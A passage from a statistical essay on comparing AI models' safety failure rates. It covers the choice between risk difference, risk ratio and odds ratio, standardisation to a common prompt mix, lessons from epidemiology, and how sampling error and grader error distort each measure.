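Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, question this kind of evidence. Earlier surveys counted how often a statistical test detected variation, and such tests can be better at detecting it on one scale than on another. For example, the filter's risk difference and odds ratio both vary between the two categories. With 100 prompts per category for each model, a standard test would detect the variation in the risk difference about 90% of the time, but the variation in the odds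 ratio only about 9% of the time. (This calculation treats the two models' results as independent.) Someone who relied on the tests would usually conclude, wrongly, that the odds ratio was constant.

Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) agree with this criticism but complain that it ignores the theoretical reasons to expect the odds ratio to vary less. Wang's reply about variation independence applies to reasons of that kind.

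Researchers also dispute whether odds ratios depend on baseline risk. Doi and colleagues found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was in 140,620 Cochrane trials. But they pooled trials of unrelated treatments, so their result is weak evidence about whether a single treatment has the same odds ratio at different baseline risks. In *Is the Odds Ratio "portable" in meta-analysis?*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked within each of 40,243 meta-analyses and found that, in most of them, trials with lower baseline risks tended to have higher odds ratios. They suggest that perhaps no measure can safely be assumed to stay the same when baseline risk changes.

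Chance could account for part of this pattern. If a trial's control group has unusually few bad outcomes by chance, its measured baseline risk is too low and its odds ratio is too high, which creates a negative correlation between the two even when the true odds ratio is constant. Still, the comparison within meta-analyses is the right one to make, and it doesn't support the claim that odds ratios are constant. Doi and colleagues also found that the risk ratio varied less between trials than the odds ratio did. They attribute this to the risk ratio's limited range when outcomes are common. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the comparison doesn't favour either measure. *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022) later reanalysed the critics' examples and defended the original position.

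Huitfeldt and colleagues find the evidence for a constant risk ratio convincing for treatments that reduce risk. They call their own argument purely theoretical, and say that testing whether the survival ratio is constant for harmful treatments should be a priority. Harmful treatments are the more relevant case for an evaluator who worries that a new model is less safe than the old one.

### Published results for AI models

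Medical trials can't show which measure varies least between categories of prompts. The obvious test would use a table of failure counts by category for two models that answered the same prompts. A search found no such table from 2025 or 2026. The MLCommons results page gives grades rather than counts, and each grade covers a range of risk ratios. Maple and colleagues' failure rates by hazard, quoted earlier, combine eight models, so they can't be used to compare two.

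CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2, compared in the previous section, are a partial substitute. If unsolved tasks count as failures, Mythos Preview failed 34.4% of the hacking challenges and GLM-5.2 failed 60.7%. Their failure rates on the science questions were 7.1% and 8.6%, respectively.

| Measure, with Mythos Preview as the baseline | Science questions | Hacking challenges |
|---|---|---|
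| Risk difference | 1.5 points | 26.3 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Odds ratio | 1.2 | 2.9 |

All three measures are higher for hacking, but the science scores are uncertain by about 2 points each. The gap between the two risk differences is nearly nine times the resulting uncertainty. The gap is about twice the uncertainty for the odds ratio (on the log scale) and about equal to it for the risk ratio. Including the uncertainty in the hacking scores would lower all three multiples. The risk ratio could therefore be the same on both benchmarks, but the risk difference almost certainly isn't. This is weak evidence about safety failures because the two benchmarks differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty.

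A proper test would need many prompts. For the filter, the odds ratio in the first category is 1.5 times that in the second. An evaluator would need about 1,150 prompts per category for this gap to be twice its standard error on the log scale, again treating the models' results as independent. With 24 prompts per category, the number Maple and colleagues used for each model, one standard error corresponds to a factor of about four. Running each prompt several times could reduce the error, but only up to a point, because repeated runs don't add new prompts.

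## Standardising both models to the same prompt mix

When two models have answered different mixes of prompts, the model with the lower overall failure rate may still be worse in every category. Standardisation prevents this by averaging each model's category failure rates with the same weights before comparing the models. The size of the gap between the models then depends on the weights, and no single set suits every purpose.

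### How a worse model can look safer

Suppose the baseline model fails on 10% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones, while the new model fails on 15% and 60%. Only 20% of the baseline's prompts were easy, compared with 80% of the new model's.

| | Baseline model's failure rate | New model's failure rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 10% | 15% | 1.59 |
| Hard prompts | 50% | 60% | 1.50 |
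| Overall, each model on its own mix | 42% | 24% | 0.44 |
| Overall, both models on half easy and half hard prompts | 30% | 37.5% | 1.40 |

The new model is worse in both categories but seems to fail little more than half as often overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It affects every measure. The reported risk difference is −18 points and the risk ratio is 0.57, but after standardising to equal shares, they are +7.5 points and 1.25.

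A smaller imbalance can have the same effect. If 20% of the baseline's prompts are easy, the new model looks safer once more than 40% of its prompts are easy. Testing both models on more prompts won't help if the mixes stay the same.

The reported odds ratio of 0.44 differs from the category values of 1.50 and 1.59 for two reasons. Giving both models the same prompt mix moves it to 1.40, which corrects for confounding by prompt mix. The remaining gap between 1.40 and the category values comes from non-collapsibility and isn't an error. An evaluator who compared 0.44 with an odds ratio of about 1.5 from a regression with category terms would conflate the two effects. The risk difference and the risk ratio are collapsible, so their standardised values lie between their category values.

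### Where unequal mixes come from

Evaluators can unintentionally give one model easier prompts than another. This can happen when they choose the most effective attack separately for each model, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, or when they drop responses, because the dropped responses tend to come from different prompts for each model.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents act in risky situations, divides each score by the number of responses that could be scored on it. Six responses from leading models were missing because sensitive content had triggered the providers' safety filters. That is too few to matter, but a stricter filter could remove many of one model's hardest prompts. Two equally safe models might each fail on 10% of 100 easy prompts and 50% of 100 hard ones. If a filter blocks half of the hard prompts for the new model and the evaluators drop them, its failure rate is 35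 out of 150, or 23%, against 30% for the baseline. This 23% is not a fair measure of either the model alone or the product with its filter. Standardising gives 30%, which is reasonable for a test of the model alone. Counting the blocked prompts as safe gives 17.5%, which is reasonable if the filter is part of the product.

Other evaluators avoid the problem by keeping the prompts the same for every model. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a safety benchmark in Chinese, gave four models the same 9,415 queries and counted the three empty responses as safe. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) instead discarded any prompt whose responses were scored inconsistently, and did so for all 20 models. This left every model with the same 226 prompts, though the results describe a slightly different set from the original.

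A study of social bias shows how much the treatment of missing answers can matter. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to show less gender bias, then tested them for other biases. Half of their multiple-choice questions were ambiguous, with too little information to choose a person, so the right answer was "unknown". The other half were clear, with enough information to choose. Before training, Mistral 7B often ignored the required answer format. On physical appearance, it gave valid answers to 757 of the 788 ambiguous questions and 714 of the 788 clear ones. After training, those counts rose to 787 and 788.

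Paraschou and colleagues left out the invalid answers, so ambiguous questions made up 51.5% of the answers before training and 50% after. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two rows are recalculated from the published accuracies and counts.

| Treatment of invalid answers | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
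| Left out, with equal weight for the two types | −11.0 | +25.1 | +7.1 |
| Counted as wrong | −7.6 | +29.6 | +11.0 |

Correcting the prompt mix changes the overall result by only 0.6 points. Counting invalid answers as wrong changes it by 4.5 points, because this also changes accuracy within each category. Standardisation can't correct a category rate that is based on a selected group of prompts.

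Deployed models receive different mixes of prompts because their users want different things. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts behind about 135,000 votes on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' responses to their own prompts. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. A failure rate measured on LMArena would not be comparable with one from, say, a companion chatbot.

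The prompt mix may change less between successive versions of the same product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes using a random sample of real traffic to forecast how often GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 categories. Inconsistencies in how the simulation regenerated responses affected the estimates more than shifts in the traffic did.

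### When two failure rates are comparable

A fair comparison requires more than a shared prompt mix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together are sufficient for comparing attack success rates, which are failure rates under attempts to make a model misbehave. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands, the quantities the reported rates are meant to estimate, are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported rates measure those estimands.

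To define an estimand, evaluators should specify what counts as a success for the attacker, what the attacker is trying to obtain, and under what conditions the attacker works. The attacker's goals form a probability distribution, and the prompt mix is part of it. Standardisation therefore gives both models the same distribution of goals across categories but changes nothing else.

For example, Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the higher rate, a goal counted as achieved if the best of 392 responses succeeded, while for the lower rate each goal got only one response. The same mismatch can arise between models. If a model fails 2% of the time on every prompt, and evaluators count a prompt as failed when any of 50 independent responses fails, its failure rate is 64%. A model that fails 4% of the time would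 look far safer if tested with one response per prompt, and re-weighting the categories would not correct this.

Measurement validity can fail because of the prompts themselves. The same authors examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts in 16 categories, some of which asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate the relevant company policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. With equal weights, that category would still supply a sixteenth of the overall failure rate. (Graders can also make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's, which the next section takes up.)

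### The calculation and the effect of the mix

Let sₖ be the share of category k in the chosen mix, with the shares adding up to 1. The standardised failure rates are

p₁(s) = Σ sₖ p₁ₖ and p₀(s) = Σ sₖ p₀ₖ

Evaluators can then calculate any of the measures from these two rates. An ordinary overall rate is the same kind of average, except that its shares come from the prompts the model answered. Evaluators can get the same result by weighting individual responses. To standardise a model's 80 easy and 20 hard responses to equal shares, they would count each easy response as 0.625 and each hard one as 2.5.

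Both models need results in every category in the prompt mix. If one model was never tested on a category, evaluators have to leave that category out for both models and state the exclusion when they describe the comparison. Very large weights are also a warning sign, because a few responses then determine much of the result. Chandler and Ishak raise this problem for medical studies whose patients differ greatly from the population of interest.

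In a second example, the baseline fails on 2% of prompts in a low-risk category and 40% in a high-risk one. The new model fails on 4% and 50%.

| | Low-risk category | High-risk category | Mix of 90% low-risk and 10% high-risk | Mix of 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model's failure rate | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 21% |
| New model's failure rate | 4% | 50% | 8.6% | 27% |
| Risk difference | 2 points | 10 points | 2.8 points | 6 points |
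| Risk ratio | 2 | 1.25 | 1.48 | 1.29 |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.39 |

Moving from the 90/10 mix to the 50/50 mix more than doubles the risk difference but lowers both ratios. The gap between the models therefore appears to widen when measured by the risk difference and narrow when measured by the risk ratio, though neither model has changed.

The risk difference rises because the high-risk category's weight goes from 10% to 50%. The risk ratio weights each category by its share of the baseline's failures. The high-risk category already accounts for 69% of those failures under the 90/10 mix, and this rises to 95% under the 50/50 mix, so the risk ratio moves toward that category's ratio of 1.25.

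The odds ratio of 1.39 is below both category values, but the 90/10 value of 1.53 is between them. The overall odds ratio is below both whenever the low-risk share is above zero but under about 88%. An evaluator who happened to use the 90/10 mix might not notice that the overall odds ratio isn't an average of the category values.

In this example the new model is worse in both categories, so it looks worse under every mix, and the choice of mix affects only the size of the gap. The choice matters more when each model is better in some categories.

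### Candidate mixes

Suppose a new model fails less often than the baseline on ordinary harmful requests, 6% against 10%, but more often on requests about weapons, 30% against 20%. The benchmark has 300 ordinary prompts and 100 about weapons. In real traffic, 1% of harmful requests concern weapons, and the evaluators consider a weapons failure five times as serious as an ordinary one.

| Choice of mix | Share of weapons prompts | Baseline's rate | New model's rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
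|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark counts | 25% | 12.5% | 12% | −0.5 points | 0.96 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 15% | 18% | +3 points | 1.20 |
| Deployment traffic | 1% | 10.1% | 6.2% | −3.9 points | 0.62 |
| Benchmark counts times severity | 62.5% | 16.3% | 21% | +4.8 points | 1.29 |

The new model looks safer under two of the mixes and less safe under the other two. The two models come out equal when weapons prompts make up about 29% of the mix.

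Benchmark counts are the default because they require no decision. But they mostly reflect how many prompts a benchmark's creators wrote or collected on each subject, and benchmarks with similar aims can have very different subject mixes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which each question is labelled by subject. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the prompts from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), but more than half of two other general-purpose benchmarks, MMLU and MixEval.

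Benchmark counts also don't resemble ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This doesn't show that the benchmark prompts are unlike real attacks, which could also be very different from ordinary queries.

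Equal weights are easy to explain and stop a large category from dominating, but they depend on how the categories are divided. Splitting the weapons category above into chemical and biological weapons would raise the combined weight of weapons from a half to two thirds, even if no prompt changed.

Deployment traffic is the natural choice for estimating how often users will see a failure. But no single traffic mix represents all uses, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings. Traffic also contains oddities. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts on LMArena that were only greetings, and 205 versions of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". A more serious objection for safety is that attackers choose their prompts. If a new model is easier to misuse for weapons, the share of weapons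 requests may rise, so the old traffic would give too little weight to the category that got worse.

Severity weights address the concern that rare failures can be the most harmful. They turn the overall failure rate into an index of harm, and reasonable people will disagree about the weights. The table multiplies them by the benchmark counts, so the result still depends on how many prompts the benchmark has in each category. Estimating expected harm in use requires multiplying severity by traffic shares instead. If 1% of requests are about weapons, a weapons failure would have to be about 40 times as serious as an ordinary one for the new model's expected harm to match the baseline's.

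Studies of capability benchmarks disagree about how much the mix matters in practice. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares 15 models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, using three sets of weights: equal weight for each subject, weight proportional to the number of questions, and double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. Changing the weights changed the scores but not the ranking. The gap between the top two models was 9.8, 10.7 and 10.5 points, respectively.

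*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports larger effects. It compares four ways of drawing 1,000-question tests, including two that copy the subject mixes of existing benchmarks, and a typical model's average accuracy varied by 3.4 points between them. For an English legal chatbot, weighting the questions toward legal knowledge and reasoning changed which of 15 models came first. These results are compatible with the MMLU result, because doubling the weight of the scientific subjects raises their share only from 40% to 57.5%, and a gap of ten points is hard to reverse. The mix matters most when models are close overall and have different strengths.

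Safety failure rates may depend more on the prompt mix than accuracy does, because they can differ greatly between categories, as they did on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark.

### Standard populations in epidemiology

Statisticians have faced the same choice since the 1840s, when they began comparing death rates between places with different shares of old and young people. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces standardisation to a dispute in London. Edwin Chadwick had compared districts by average age at death. In January 1844 the actuary F.G.P. Neison replied that no two districts had the same distribution of ages, and proposed calculating what each district's result would be if its population had the same age distribution as London as a whole.

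Statisticians now call this direct standardisation, the method described above with age groups in place of prompt categories. In 1883 William Ogle began using it routinely in official reports for England and Wales, with the 1881 census as the standard population. Hamburg began using it the same year. The International Statistical Institute then debated the best international standard at several meetings.

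The standard population could come from a census, a capital city or another source. If everyone uses the same one, differences in the standardised rates can't come from differences in age structure. AI evaluators could likewise agree on a prompt mix without having to show that it is the true mix.

Neison also described indirect standardisation, which applies the standard population's death rates to the age structure of the group under study to calculate an expected number of deaths. Dividing the actual deaths by the expected deaths gives the standardised mortality ratio. In 1851 Neison reported 357 deaths among heavy drinkers, compared with 110 expected from the general population's rates, a ratio of about 3.25.

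This method is popular because it doesn't require the group's deaths to be broken down by age. For AI models, an evaluator would need the new model's total failures and prompt mix, plus the baseline's failure rate in each category. In this section's opening example, the new model failed on 24% of its prompts. At the baseline's rates, it would have failed on 18% of them, so the ratio is 1.33. This is a correct risk ratio for the new model's own mix.

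The method does not work when evaluators use such ratios to compare several models with one another. Suppose a third model fails slightly more often than the new model in both categories, but only 20% of its prompts are easy.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Share of easy prompts | Actual rate | Expected rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 15% | 60% | 80% | 24% | 18% | 1.33 |
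| Third model | 16% | 62% | 20% | 52.8% | 42% | 1.26 |

The third model is worse on both kinds of prompt but has the lower ratio. Each ratio compares a model with the baseline on that model's own prompt mix, so the two ratios describe different sets of prompts. Direct standardisation to equal shares of the two kinds of prompt gives failure rates of 39% for the third model and 37.5% for the other.

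Keiding and Clayton credit the statistician Udny Yule with pointing out faults of this kind in 1934. They describe indirect standardisation as depending on an implicit statistical model. The comparison would be fair if each AI model's risk ratio against the baseline were the same in every category, because its standardised ratio would then be the same for any prompt mix, but the previous section showed that this is a strong assumption.

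### Arguments for and against a fixed mix

A fixed mix makes results comparable across reports and dates. The baseline in the second example fails on 5.8% of prompts under the 90/10 mix and 21% under the 50/50 mix. If a developer switched from the first mix to the second between annual reports, the same model would seem nearly four times as likely to fail. Fixing the mix in advance also prevents developers from choosing one that gives the result they want. In the weapons example, a developer who chose the mix after seeing the results could report almost any risk difference from −4 to +10 points.

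Critics can object that any fixed set of weights is arbitrary and reflects its designers' priorities, as Jung and colleagues argue about leaderboards. In their analysis of LMArena, the ranking of models on data processing correlated at only 0.60 with the overall ranking. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people choose and weight categories, and tested it with ten participants. LMArena's rankings come from users' preferences rather than failure rates, but the same reasoning applies to a hospital or school choosing a model.

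This objection is weaker than it looks because a report can use a fixed mix for its headline figure and also publish the results for each category, so that readers can apply their own weights.

An overall figure can also hide a category that got worse. Paraschou and colleagues found that training made all three models more accurate overall on questions about physical appearance, but less accurate on the ambiguous ones. Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.3 points on ambiguous questions and gained 20.3 on clear ones, so its overall accuracy rose by 3.0 points. "Masking" describes this better than their term, "Simpson's paradox", which would require accuracy to fall on both types of question while rising overall.

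Totals can also mask differences between models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* examines pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other. The median gap in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, but the median of the average absolute gap across subjects was 4.70 points. Some increase is inevitable, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in an overall score but not in an average of absolute gaps, and chance adds to the gaps in small categories. Still, 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science and art and sports. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* recommends reporting results for the worst tenth of subjects alongside the average. Masking is a reason to publish category results but not to avoid standardisation, since unstandardised totals hide just as much.

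Incompatible taxonomies are a bigger obstacle. MLCommons uses 12 hazard categories in its main safety benchmark and 11 in its jailbreak benchmark, while *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* uses 10 safety domains. No common set of weights can apply until someone maps the categories onto one another. Labels can also be misleading. When the BenchHub team relabelled English-language benchmarks with a single classifier, 65.1% of the questions fell outside the subjects that their benchmarks advertised. (The classifier's subject labels were right about 87% of the time, so some of these mismatches are its own errors.)

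Even if two reports use the same categories and weights, one may have harder prompts within each category, and this kind of difference can reverse a comparison. In 1882 the statistician Harald Westergaard compared 341 deaths among Danish doctors with the number expected from the death rates of men of the same ages. National rates gave 301 expected deaths, so doctors seemed to die 13% more often than other men. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and rural districts, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors seemed to die 13% less often. Most doctors lived in Copenhagen or the towns, where death rates were higher, and standardising by age alone did not account for this.

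Westergaard advised dividing the data further until the results stopped changing. This is good advice for AI evaluations if the evaluator tracks the standardised failure rates, but it is a poor test for category odds ratios because they are non-collapsible.

Differences in difficulty within categories also affect the measures unequally. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* explains that in medicine, a subgroup's risk ratio, unlike its odds ratio, doesn't depend on its mix of baseline risks, provided the populations don't differ in anything that changes the risk ratio. So if a new model doubled the failure rate on every prompt, two benchmarks of different difficulty would give the same risk ratio but generally different odds ratios.

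A fixed mix is most useful for a series of tests that share categories and a method of writing prompts, such as a developer's reports on successive models. If organisations use different prompts, applying the same weights would remove only part of that difference, and their results could look more comparable than they are. Testing both models on the same prompts is better than any correction afterward.

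### What readers need to re-weight results

Readers who want a different mix from the one in a report need different information for each measure.

| Measure | Information needed for each category, besides the new mix | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | Risk difference | Average the differences, weighted by the new shares |
| Risk ratio | Risk ratio and baseline failure rate | Average the ratios, weighted by each category's share of the baseline's failures under the new mix |
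| Safe-response ratio | Safe-response ratio and baseline failure rate | Average the ratios, weighted by each category's share of the baseline's safe responses under the new mix |
| Odds ratio | Odds ratio and baseline failure rate | Work out the new model's failure rates, average each model's rates, then calculate the odds ratio |

Each mix needs its own weights for the two risk ratios. In the second example, a reader who applied the 90/10 mix's weights to the 50/50 mix would get a risk ratio of 1.48 instead of 1.29. No set of weights would work for the odds ratio, but the reader can still calculate the new model's failure rates from the odds ratios and baseline rates, and start again from those.

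Colnet and colleagues distinguish these two approaches by what must stay the same in the new setting. Averaging failure rates works for every measure, but each model's failure rate in each category must stay the same. Averaging category effects works only for collapsible measures, but only the effects must stay the same. Suppose a company's weapons requests are harder than the benchmark's, so that both models fail 5 percentage points more often on them. Averaging the benchmark's category differences would still give the right risk difference. Averaging risk ratios also requires the baseline model's failure rates in the new setting, which the company would have to measure.

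If a report publishes the number of responses and failures for each model in each category, readers can calculate the category rates, apply any prompt mix and choose any measure themselves. Rounded percentages are less useful, especially when failures are rare. A rate that rounds to 0% could mean no failures or one in 300, and the risk ratio may depend entirely on which it is.

Category counts don't show how often both models failed on the same prompt. Readers therefore need results for each prompt to calculate the paired odds ratio, and they also need them to regroup the prompts into new categories. Similarly, Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

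## Sampling error and grading error in each measure

When failures are rare, one or two chance failures can change a risk ratio several-fold, and so can a grader that wrongly flags a few safe responses. The risk difference changes by only a small number of percentage points, but it can also mislead if the grader makes more errors on one model's responses than on the other's.

### A few failures in a thousand prompts

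Suppose the new model fails on 3 of 1,000 prompts and the baseline fails on 1 of another 1,000. The estimated risk ratio is 3, but four failures are very little evidence that the models differ. If both models had the same failure rate, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split of four failures at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would occur 62.5% of the time.

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for a single rate and for the difference between two. Statisticians usually calculate the standard errors of ratios on the log scale. In the table, x₁ and x₀ are the two models' failure counts, and n is the number of prompts each model answered.

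| Measure | Standard error | Estimate for 3 against 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n] | 0.2 points | −0.19 to 0.59 points |
| Risk ratio (log) | √[1/x₁ + 1/x₀ − 2/n] | 3 | 0.31 to 29 |
| Safe-response ratio (log) | √[1/(n − x₁) + 1/(n − x₀) − 2/n] | 0.998 | 0.994 to 1.002 |
| Odds ratio (log) | √[1/x₁ + 1/(n − x₁) + 1/x₀ + 1/(n − x₀)] | 3.01 | 0.31 to 29 |

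The interval for the difference is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a ratio, the limits are the estimate divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × standard error). Both formulas are approximations, and with so few failures the upper limit of 29 is too low. Using the exact probability of each possible split gives a range of 0.24 to about 157 for the risk ratio.

The models may not be equally safe, even though the interval for the risk difference is narrow. If the baseline's true rate is 0.1%, an increase of 0.59 points would make failures about seven times as common.

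The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of failures, so evaluators need very large tests when failures are rare.

| Failures | Prompts per model | Interval for risk difference | Interval for risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 1 | 1,000 | −0.19 to 0.59 points | 0.31 to 29 |
| 30 against 10 | 10,000 | 0.08 to 0.32 points | 1.5 to 6.1 |
| 300 against 100 | 100,000 | 0.16 to 0.24 points | 2.4 to 3.8 |
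| 300 against 100 | 1,000 | 16.6 to 23.4 points | 2.4 to 3.7 |

### When a model never fails

If the baseline has no failures, the risk ratio, the odds ratio and their standard errors are undefined. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each model's count of failures and to its count of safe responses. If a model has 3 failures in 1,000 prompts and the baseline has none in 1,000, this gives a risk ratio of 7, with an interval of 0.36 to 135. That estimate depends largely on the amount added, since adding 0.1 would give 31 and adding 1 would give 4. The exact method needs no added counts and gives a lower limit of 0.41 and no upper limit, which is a fairer description of what the evaluator knows.

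The risk difference can still be calculated, but the formula for its standard error treats the baseline's failure rate as known to be exactly zero. An upper bound on that rate is more informative. A model with a failure rate of p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of no failures in n independent prompts, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3% after no failures in 1,000 prompts, and about 12% after none in 24, the number of prompts per hazard in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark.

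This makes AILuminate's top grade, which requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, hard to verify. A system would need to have no violations on about 3,000 prompts for its upper bound to be that low. Maple and colleagues report that the benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a practice set and an official one. If the split is even and the 12 hazards have equal shares, each hazard has about 1,000 official prompts. Having no violations on one hazard would then be compatible with a true rate three times the threshold.

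### Testing both models on the same prompts

The calculations so far treat the two sets of results as independent. When both models answer the same prompts, they often fail on the same ones, and this overlap reduces the uncertainty about the gap. Let b be the number of prompts that only the new model fails and c the number that only the baseline fails. The standard errors become

risk difference: √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

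log risk ratio: √[(b + c) / (x₁x₀)]

If the baseline's one failure in 1,000 is on a prompt that the new model also fails, pairing the results by prompt narrows the interval for the risk difference to between −0.08 and 0.48 percentage points, and the interval for the risk ratio to between 0.6 and 15. If the two models' four failures are on four different prompts, pairing barely changes either interval. The standard error of the paired odds ratio on the log scale is √(1/b + 1/c), where b and c are the numbers of prompts that only the new model fails and that only the baseline fails.

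By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance (the square of the standard error) of their difference without extra data. Running each prompt twice instead of once also cuts the variance of a model's overall failure rate, by a third if prompts' failure rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In that case, no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In one comparison in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per question and 3.5 after averaging over five successive training checkpoints.

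Related prompts have the opposite effect. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Safety tests have the same problem when they include several rewordings of one request or several jailbreaks applied to it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small. To correct for this, it resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together.

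The right standard error also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST points out that the usual formula is valid for estimating performance on the wider population of similar questions, but gives needlessly wide intervals for performance on the benchmark's own questions, where only the model's answers vary by chance.

### Pooling sparse categories

With only a few failures per category, the category ratios are too unstable to average, and some may not exist. Mantel and Haenszel's method, published in 1959, adds up the numerators and denominators across categories before dividing. For the odds ratio, it is

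Σ (new model's failures × baseline's safe responses / Nₖ) ÷ Σ (new model's safe responses × baseline's failures / Nₖ)

where Nₖ is the total number of responses in category k from both models. Suppose there are three categories of 24 prompts, and the new model has 2, 1 and 3 failures while the baseline has 0, 1 and 1. The first category has no odds ratio of its own, but it still contributes to the pooled value of 3.2.

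The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio estimates one odds ratio, assuming all the categories share it. In the two-category example, this pooled value is 9, while the odds ratio standardised to equal shares of easy and hard prompts is 5.44. They differ because the pooled value describes the gap within a category and the standardised value describes the gap over the whole set. If the category odds ratios differ, the pooled value is a weighted average of them, but the weights depend partly on the new model's results and don't correspond to any chosen prompt mix.

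The Mantel-Haenszel method also has versions for the risk difference and the risk ratio. For the risk difference, *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) gives category k the weight n₁ₖn₀ₖ / (n₁ₖ + n₀ₖ), where n₁ₖ and n₀ₖ are the two groups' sizes in that category. If both models answer the same prompts, this weight is half the number of prompts in the category, so the pooled difference equals the overall difference. The pooled risk ratio also equals the overall risk ratio in that case, so the distinction between pooling and standardising matters only for the odds ratio.

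The weighting of categories matters for every measure when the models answered different mixes of prompts. Suppose the new model's failure rate is 2 percentage points higher than the baseline's on easy prompts and 20 points higher on hard ones. Each model answered 100 easy prompts, but the new model answered only 10 hard prompts and the baseline 190. The Mantel–Haenszel weights are then 50 for easy prompts and 9.5 for hard ones, so the pooled difference is 4.9 points. Weighting the categories equally gives 11. Glimm (2026), in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect*, shows that the associated significance test also depends on how many prompts each model answered. It tests whether the average risk difference is zero, even if the differences vary, when the ratio between the two models' prompt counts is the same in every category, and otherwise tests a differently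 weighted average.

Mantel-Haenszel methods are still useful for small samples. Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials*, simulated trials with 30 to 150 patients. Several methods that averaged predictions from a logistic regression produced too many false positives in the smallest trials, while the Mantel-Haenszel test remained reliable. (The usual standard errors for these methods assume independent groups, so an evaluator with shared prompts should resample prompts within each category instead.)

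### How a grader's mistakes change each measure

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a faulty grader. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real failures that the grader catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected observed failure rate as

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

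If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, subtracting one observed failure rate from the other cancels the constant FPR term, so the observed risk difference is the true one multiplied by TPR − FPR, whatever the baseline rate. In a ratio, the FPR stays in both the numerator and the denominator and pulls the result toward 1. The table assumes a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01.

| True failure rates | Risk difference, true → observed | Risk ratio, true → observed | Odds ratio, true → observed |
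|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 0.4 → 0.36 points | 5 → 1.33 | 5.0 → 1.33 |
| 1% and 5% | 4 → 3.6 points | 5 → 2.9 | 5.2 → 3.0 |
| 10% and 50% | 40 → 35.6 points | 5 → 4.6 | 9 → 7.6 |

In the first row, the grader flags 1.09% of the baseline's responses and 1.45% of the new model's. Most of those flags are false, and both models have almost the same number of false ones. A test with a million prompts would give a very precise but wrong risk ratio of 1.33.

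False flags distort the risk ratio, but missed failures alone don't, because without false flags both measured failure rates equal the true rates multiplied by the same true positive rate. Missed failures distort the safe-response ratio, especially when safe responses are rare, but false flags alone leave it unchanged. Either kind of mistake changes the odds ratio.

### Does the bias cancel in AILuminate's ratio?

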